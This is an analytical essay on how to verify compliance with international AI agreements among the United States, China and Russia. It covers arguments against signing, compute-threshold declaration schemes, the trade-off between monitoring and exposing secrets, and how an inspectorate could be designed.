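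Companies have made promises too. In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House commitment to internal controls and independent audits, part of what Duball describes as a self-regulatory approach (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). They are due to hire outside auditors by 31 December and to meet further deadlines in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The public will soon know whether they met the first deadline, but hiring an auditor costs a large company very little, and the signatories are all American. Meeting the deadlines would not show whether the United States, let alone China, would keep a treaty that stopped its companies from building something they wanted.

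### The case against signing

Some analysts think past compliance already shows whether a state would keep an agreement on AI. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, written for the National Institute for Public Policy, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that China favours AI agreements for two reasons. They say it intends to cheat, knowing that American law would make American companies obey while the Communist Party would let Chinese companies ignore the rules. They add that China is behind in advanced models and chips, so it would gain if everyone else slowed down.

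They compare this with Germany under the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet nuclear arms control, and add that China has accepted the benefits of trade agreements while avoiding the obligations. They put the chance that a treaty would really limit advanced AI work in autocratic states at "essentially zero". Instead, they want the United States and its allies to deny China chips, chipmaking tools, software and trained people.

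The historical record is mixed. The Soviet Union violated the ban on biological weapons on a massive scale, but during the same years it destroyed its intermediate-range missiles in front of American inspectors. Dodge and Hochberg blame the failure of the Treaty of Versailles on countries that lacked the will to enforce it, so the case illustrates the risk of weak enforcement as much as the risk of German cheating. China's conduct in trade helps predict whether it would keep an AI agreement only if it would face similar pressures there.

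Much of their forecast does not depend on China's record. They expect cheating because AI is valuable and no independent court could stop the Chinese government, and both would be true even if China had kept every earlier promise. The two motives they describe also conflict. If China wants an agreement because it slows the United States down, it would lose that benefit if the United States discovered a breach and left. China would still cheat if it expected to get away with it, so the argument depends on whether others could catch it.

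Dodge and Hochberg think they could not. The same AI model can draft a legal brief and then a fraudulent email campaign, with no change that an inspector could see. They also say that computing time, finished models and engineering talent cannot be inspected or capped. (They say the AI model Claude largely wrote this part of the article, which they then edited.) As evidence that governments track chips poorly, they cite Singapore's 2025 fraud charges against three men over the destination of servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. They also cite a Reuters review of more than fifty Chinese tender documents, in which at least eleven organisations sought restricted chips through cloud services.

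Those cases show that chips cross borders despite export controls, a problem any AI treaty would have to address. They aren't evidence that China violated an agreement, because China never agreed to American export controls. They are also a problem for the policy that Dodge and Hochberg prefer, because a government that cannot tell where advanced chips are will struggle to deny them to a rival, just as it will struggle to verify a treaty.

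*AI Dialogue with China*, from the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, takes a milder position, supporting talks but no signed agreement. It cites Japan, which left the Washington Naval Treaty openly after its partners had spent years planning their navies around the limits, and the Soviet Union, which stayed in the Biological Weapons Convention and cheated. The institute expects both dangers in AI, because AI has no measure equivalent to a warship's tonnage and a lawful research programme would look the same as an unlawful one. It favours a crisis hotline and voluntary norms.

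Tonnage was a worse measure than this implies, since several navies understated the weight of their ships for years. Japan gave two years' notice before the naval limits ended, which gave its partners time to respond. Two years is a very long time in AI, so the same notice period might let a state leave and build a far stronger model before its partners could catch up. Both cases are also failures, so they cannot show how often such treaties fail.

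### Designing for a partner nobody trusts

Other researchers accept that the parties will distrust each other and ask what an agreement would need to work anyway. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker concluded that, with enough preparation, verifying limits on large-scale AI development need not be harder than problems nuclear inspectors had already managed. Engineers would have to develop affordable ways to check what chips have been doing without exposing secrets, and governments would have to set up a partial system early so that they could extend it quickly when they wanted to.

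Akash Wasil and three co-authors compared ten methods of finding unauthorised training runs and data centres in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024). Some, such as satellite images, energy monitoring and whistleblowers, need no help from the suspected state. Inspections of data centres and chip factories need its permission, and other methods depend on features of the chips, such as a means of reporting their location. The paper also lists ways to evade each method, which is a good reason to use several together.

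The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival, proposed a full treaty in 2025. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the size of training runs, track AI chips, check how their owners use them, and ban research that would let developers get around the cap. The institute wrote the proposal for parties that don't trust each other, and it admits that the political will for it does not yet exist.

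Lamberth and Scharre examine the harder case of weapons that contain AI. A missile or drone that chooses its own targets can look exactly like one that a person controls. Even if inspectors could read the software, the owner could replace it after they left, much faster than it could build another missile. Devices that continuously monitored the software would detect such changes, but a routine improvement on the eve of a conflict could also set off an alarm and convince a rival that the treaty had collapsed.

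They suggest limiting things that outsiders can see. States that fear swarms of intelligent small drones could ban all small armed drones, intelligent or not. Cold War treaties did something similar when they limited whole classes of missile instead of only those with nuclear warheads. The negotiators in Geneva may dislike such a ban because it would prohibit weapons that many armies already use and that nobody considers especially troubling.

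All of this work makes a state's character less important, but not irrelevant. Nobody has tested the new methods against a government that was trying hard to defeat them. Good detection also achieves little if nobody acts on the result, as happened with the Russian 9M729 missile. Still, a negotiator who proposed strict inspections early could learn something about a state's present intentions if it refused.

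### Seeing a breach without seeing everything else

States that intend to keep an agreement may still refuse inspections, as the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). To be sure that a rival is complying, a state needs to see inside the rival's military facilities, but what it learns there may also help it win a war or an arms race. The inspected state therefore has to weigh the benefit of the agreement against this danger, and sometimes no level of access satisfies both sides.

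An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose an agreement is worth 10 units to each state, before counting the value of any secrets it must reveal. A state that cheats gains another 30 but loses 60 if caught, so it will comply only if the chance of detection is at least 50%.

| Monitoring | Chance of catching a cheat | Value of secrets exposed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and spies | 20% | 1 | Both would cheat |
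| Records of chip use as well | 60% | 6 | The agreement works |
| Inspectors inside data centres as well | 90% | 15 | Neither will sign |

Vaynman and Tristan Volpe have studied how two features of a technology affect this trade-off: how easily an outsider can distinguish its military uses from its civilian ones, and how far it is integrated into the rest of the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors need closer access when the uses look alike. If the technology is also widely integrated, that access exposes more information unrelated to the treaty.

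*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) illustrates the point with missiles and biology. A missile silo is large, stays in one place and has no civilian purpose, so satellites can count silos without revealing much else. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or germ weapons, and the plant around it may contain legitimate trade secrets. This helps explain why the Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors, although disputes over export controls and biodefence also contributed.

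AI falls between the two. A large data centre is about as easy to find as a missile silo, but it is much harder for an outsider to tell what its chips are computing. The same machines may serve hospital research, a commercial chatbot and an intelligence agency.

### A duty to declare large training runs

Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, applies these ideas to a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China. Each country would have to declare in advance any training run above a set threshold of training compute, the amount of calculation used to build a model. An undeclared or unmonitored run above the threshold would be a violation. AI companies, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters would keep records that nobody could alter without leaving traces. A joint technical body would compare those records with lists of chips and could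 ask for access if it found discrepancies.

This agreement is much shallower than a cap because it lets both states build whatever they like. Its purpose is to have each state warn the other. Daley thinks both states might want this if neither expects a small lead to last and both fear an emergency scramble to catch up. A state that expected a permanent lead would have no reason to warn its rival.

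A rough calculation shows what the inspectors would be looking for. Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ operations and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The run then needs 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days. To finish in 100 days, a developer would need some 29,000 chips. If each uses 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, the site would draw about 40 megawatts. (The figures for the chips are illustrative.)

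A building like that is hard to hide, because someone has to buy the chips, most of which pass through a few manufacturers, and a power company has to supply the electricity. But many lawful data centres are just as large, so the power use shows only that a big run is possible. To learn whether one is under way, inspectors would need data on how the chips are connected and how busy they are, or some evidence about the calculation itself.

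A developer could also divide the work among several sites. If four sites shared a run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations equally, each would perform 3 × 10²⁵, well below the threshold. The treaty's threshold would therefore have to apply to the total computation used for a model, wherever it took place. Some of the sites might belong to different companies or be in countries that had not joined. Daley accepts that a real agreement would need the cooperation of other states that host chips and cloud services.

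Better training methods cause a different problem, because a developer can comply fully and still build a model as capable as those the threshold was meant to cover. Lamberth and Scharre cite research finding that the computation needed for a given level of performance in image recognition halved every nine months from 2012 to 2021. At that rate, a model that first required 10²⁶ operations would require one-sixteenth as many after three years. In the example above, about 1,800 chips drawing 2.5 megawatts could then train it in 100 days. If training methods for today's models are improving faster, the threshold would become obsolete sooner.

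Lowering the threshold every year would help, but it would bring many more ordinary projects under inspection and still miss some gains in ability. Daley notes that a reasoning model can acquire new abilities without a new training run when its owner lets it compute for longer while answering. A state could therefore declare every training run and still increase its military advantage.

AI also improves the tools for analysing the data. An analyst could use simple reports on chip use to work out how often a company starts experiments, or how reliable a country's supply of computing power is, particularly by combining them with satellite images and job advertisements. The rival could also store the reports and study them later with better tools. In the invented example, suppose new software raised the detection rate from records of chip use from 60% to 75%, but also raised the value of the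 exposed secrets from 6 to 11. The agreement would then do each state more harm than good, so better monitoring would have ended it. The states might settle on less detailed records, but they would have to bargain again whenever the software improved.

Daley wants designers of verification systems to aim for what he calls filterability. A filterable system reveals whether a state complied and as little else as possible, and it lets the inspected state check what others collected. Researchers have reduced the disclosure of unneeded information in six limited verification tasks, but nobody knows whether their methods would work across a whole treaty against a hostile intelligence service.

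Even then, governments would have to decide how much doubt to tolerate. Early in 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Both governments based their numbers on how much risk they would accept, not on seismology. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, which were the ones that would have required inspections.

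Opponents of a nuclear test ban could always describe some way to muffle an explosion and call any remaining chance of evasion unacceptable, while supporters stressed how difficult evasion would be. Drawing on the political scientist Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, Daley expects the same argument over computing thresholds. Opponents of an AI agreement could point to every imaginable hidden cluster. A state's compliance record affects this dispute because an old Soviet or Chinese violation may lead a legislature to demand that monitors detect smaller training runs, even though it doesn't help engineers determine how small a run the monitors can detect. Meeting that demand requires more access, which makes both sides more afraid of spying.

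### The United States, China and Russia

Downs and Jones would ask whether an AI agreement would become burdensome for the same reasons as the treaties a state broke or left, and whether the state would value it no more than it valued those treaties. The answers differ by country and by type of AI agreement.

The United States left the ABM Treaty because it wanted a technology that the treaty prohibited. A cap on training compute would create similar pressure whenever American companies wanted to build a larger model than the cap allowed. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, The Straits Times reported. An administration with that priority would probably value a cap less than Washington valued the ABM Treaty in the 1970s. Both conditions therefore seem to hold, and the American withdrawals are relevant evidence. They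 suggest that the United States is more likely to withdraw openly, particularly after an election, than to cheat secretly.

A duty to declare training runs would put less pressure on the United States, because its companies could keep developing AI. The country's delay in destroying its chemical weapons is almost irrelevant to either agreement, because neither requires building facilities to destroy weapons.

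An AI agreement with China would resemble its promises on missile exports and the 2015 cyber understanding more than its nuclear or biological commitments. A Chinese AI company could have a commercial motive to exceed an agreed threshold, and outsiders would struggle, as they did in those two cases, to tell whether the government had approved.

It is much less certain that China would value an AI agreement more than its export promises. Those promises mainly brought it relief from American sanctions, while declarations of American training runs would give it early warning of what its strongest competitor was building. China may have the most to learn from such an exchange because it is behind, but monitoring might also reveal how few advanced chips it has and where its supply is weakest.

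Russia's worst violations served its armed forces, and it suspended New START during a war. It is not among the leading developers of large AI models, so a limit on very large training runs would require little of it, and its compliance would prove little. A rule on autonomous weapons would burden Russia most in wartime, when it would most want such weapons, and its resistance in Geneva suggests that it would not value the rule highly. Its past breaches are therefore better evidence of how it would treat limits on autonomous weapons than limits on training.

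Some of these judgements could reverse within a few years without any change in either government's compliance record. If China overtook the United States in AI, China might be the one that found a cap intolerable, and Washington the one that wanted warning.

### What earlier treaties did not have to deal with

Governments ordered, owned and stored most of the weapons in the older record. Private companies now build the leading AI models and run many of the data centres. Daley expects companies, export-control authorities and intelligence agencies, each with its own secrets and incentives, to carry out much of an AI agreement. A government could intend to comply and not know that a company had crossed the agreement's threshold. It could also use a company to hide its own violation. Its conduct with its own missiles does little to distinguish these cases, and its success in policing exporters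 is probably better evidence.

Dodge and Hochberg expect this difference to favour China, because American companies would obey the law. They may be right, but an open legal system would also make an American breach easier to discover through lawsuits, journalists or employees. For similar assurance about Chinese companies, American negotiators would need more intrusive inspections in China than China needed in the United States, and China might refuse unequal terms.

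How long a violation takes may matter more than ownership. A large radar took five years or more to build, which gave opponents many chances to notice it. If monitors have an independent 5% chance of discovering a violation each month, they have a 95% chance of finding it over five years, but only a 14% chance over a three-month training run. Methods good enough for missile defence could therefore miss most violations involving AI, even if they worked just as well each month.

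If a few months' lead could be decisive, the old punishments would also be much less effective at deterring cheating. A state that expects its new model to give it a lasting advantage has more to gain by cheating, and may expect its rivals to be too weak to punish it. No past treaty gave governments quite that incentive to cheat, so a state that complied when it had less to gain may not comply with an AI agreement. But leads in AI may stay short and rivals may be able to catch up, which would make a declaration system much easier to sustain.

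A breach involving AI is also harder to undo. Gorbachev could demolish the Krasnoyarsk radar, and satellites could observe the demolition. A trained model is a set of files, and its owner can copy it before anyone finds the violation, then delete one copy in front of inspectors. Owners can also lose control of a model by accident. Lamberth and Scharre note that Meta's LLaMA language model leaked onto a public message board despite the company's attempts to restrict it. They add that running a trained model takes far less computing power than training it, so controls on chips are much less effective once a model has been trained.

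Daley concludes that finding a forbidden training run after someone has copied the model provides information but no warning. Monitors would have to check during training, and the parties would need a fast way to challenge a suspicious run and a scale of responses agreed beforehand, perhaps starting with closer inspection and rising to a loss of market access. The Soviet Union promised to demolish the Krasnoyarsk radar six years after its discovery, but the parties might have to settle a dispute over a training run within weeks.

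### Who would do the inspecting

In June 2026, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari of the Alva Myrdal Centre published *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, which compares 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. The parties to two-state treaties did the inspecting themselves 95% of the time. Under the INF Treaty, for instance, thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Treaties with many members used an international body 47% of the time, compared with 5% for two-state treaties.

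Large groups of states have good reasons to prefer a common inspectorate. Hundreds of mutual inspections would be very hard to organise, and a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as propaganda. International inspectors also used remote monitoring, such as cameras and electronic seals, eight or nine times as often as inspectors sent by a rival. Remote monitoring would suit AI, because annual visits could miss several complete training runs.

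In the data, all ten promises not to interfere with another state's satellites and sensors, and all seven bans on concealment, came from two-party treaties. An AI agreement with many members might need similar promises, because states would probably rely partly on their own intelligence about chips and electricity. These figures show which provisions negotiators chose, but not whether they worked. States that trusted each other enough to allow cameras may have been the most likely to comply anyway. The work, like the centre's count of agreements without oversight, came out of a two-day research event.

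Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new organisation whose network would continuously monitor power use, chip exports and cloud services. Inspectors would visit the largest sites routinely and others when the data looked odd. An unusual pattern of computation would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so no government would have to accuse another. The automatic trigger addresses a weakness of the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose members have never used their right to demand such an inspection.

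Automatic triggers could overwhelm the inspectors, however. Suppose the network monitors 1,000 data centres, two of which are hiding forbidden training runs. If the trigger flags 90% of violators and 2% of the others, it will produce about 20 false alarms for every two real ones. Each false alarm would expose an innocent site, and perhaps its secrets, to foreign inspectors. The organisation could reduce the damage by first asking for something less revealing, such as electricity bills or a sample of chip records, and sending people only if the answer was unsatisfactory, but a violator could use the delay to finish training.

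Staffing would be difficult too. International inspectors earn roughly $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW already loses experienced people because it limits them to seven years' service. The chemical convention's inspection procedures have needed little revision since 1997, but an AI inspectorate might have to rewrite its own every year or two, and the companies it inspects would be eager to hire its staff.
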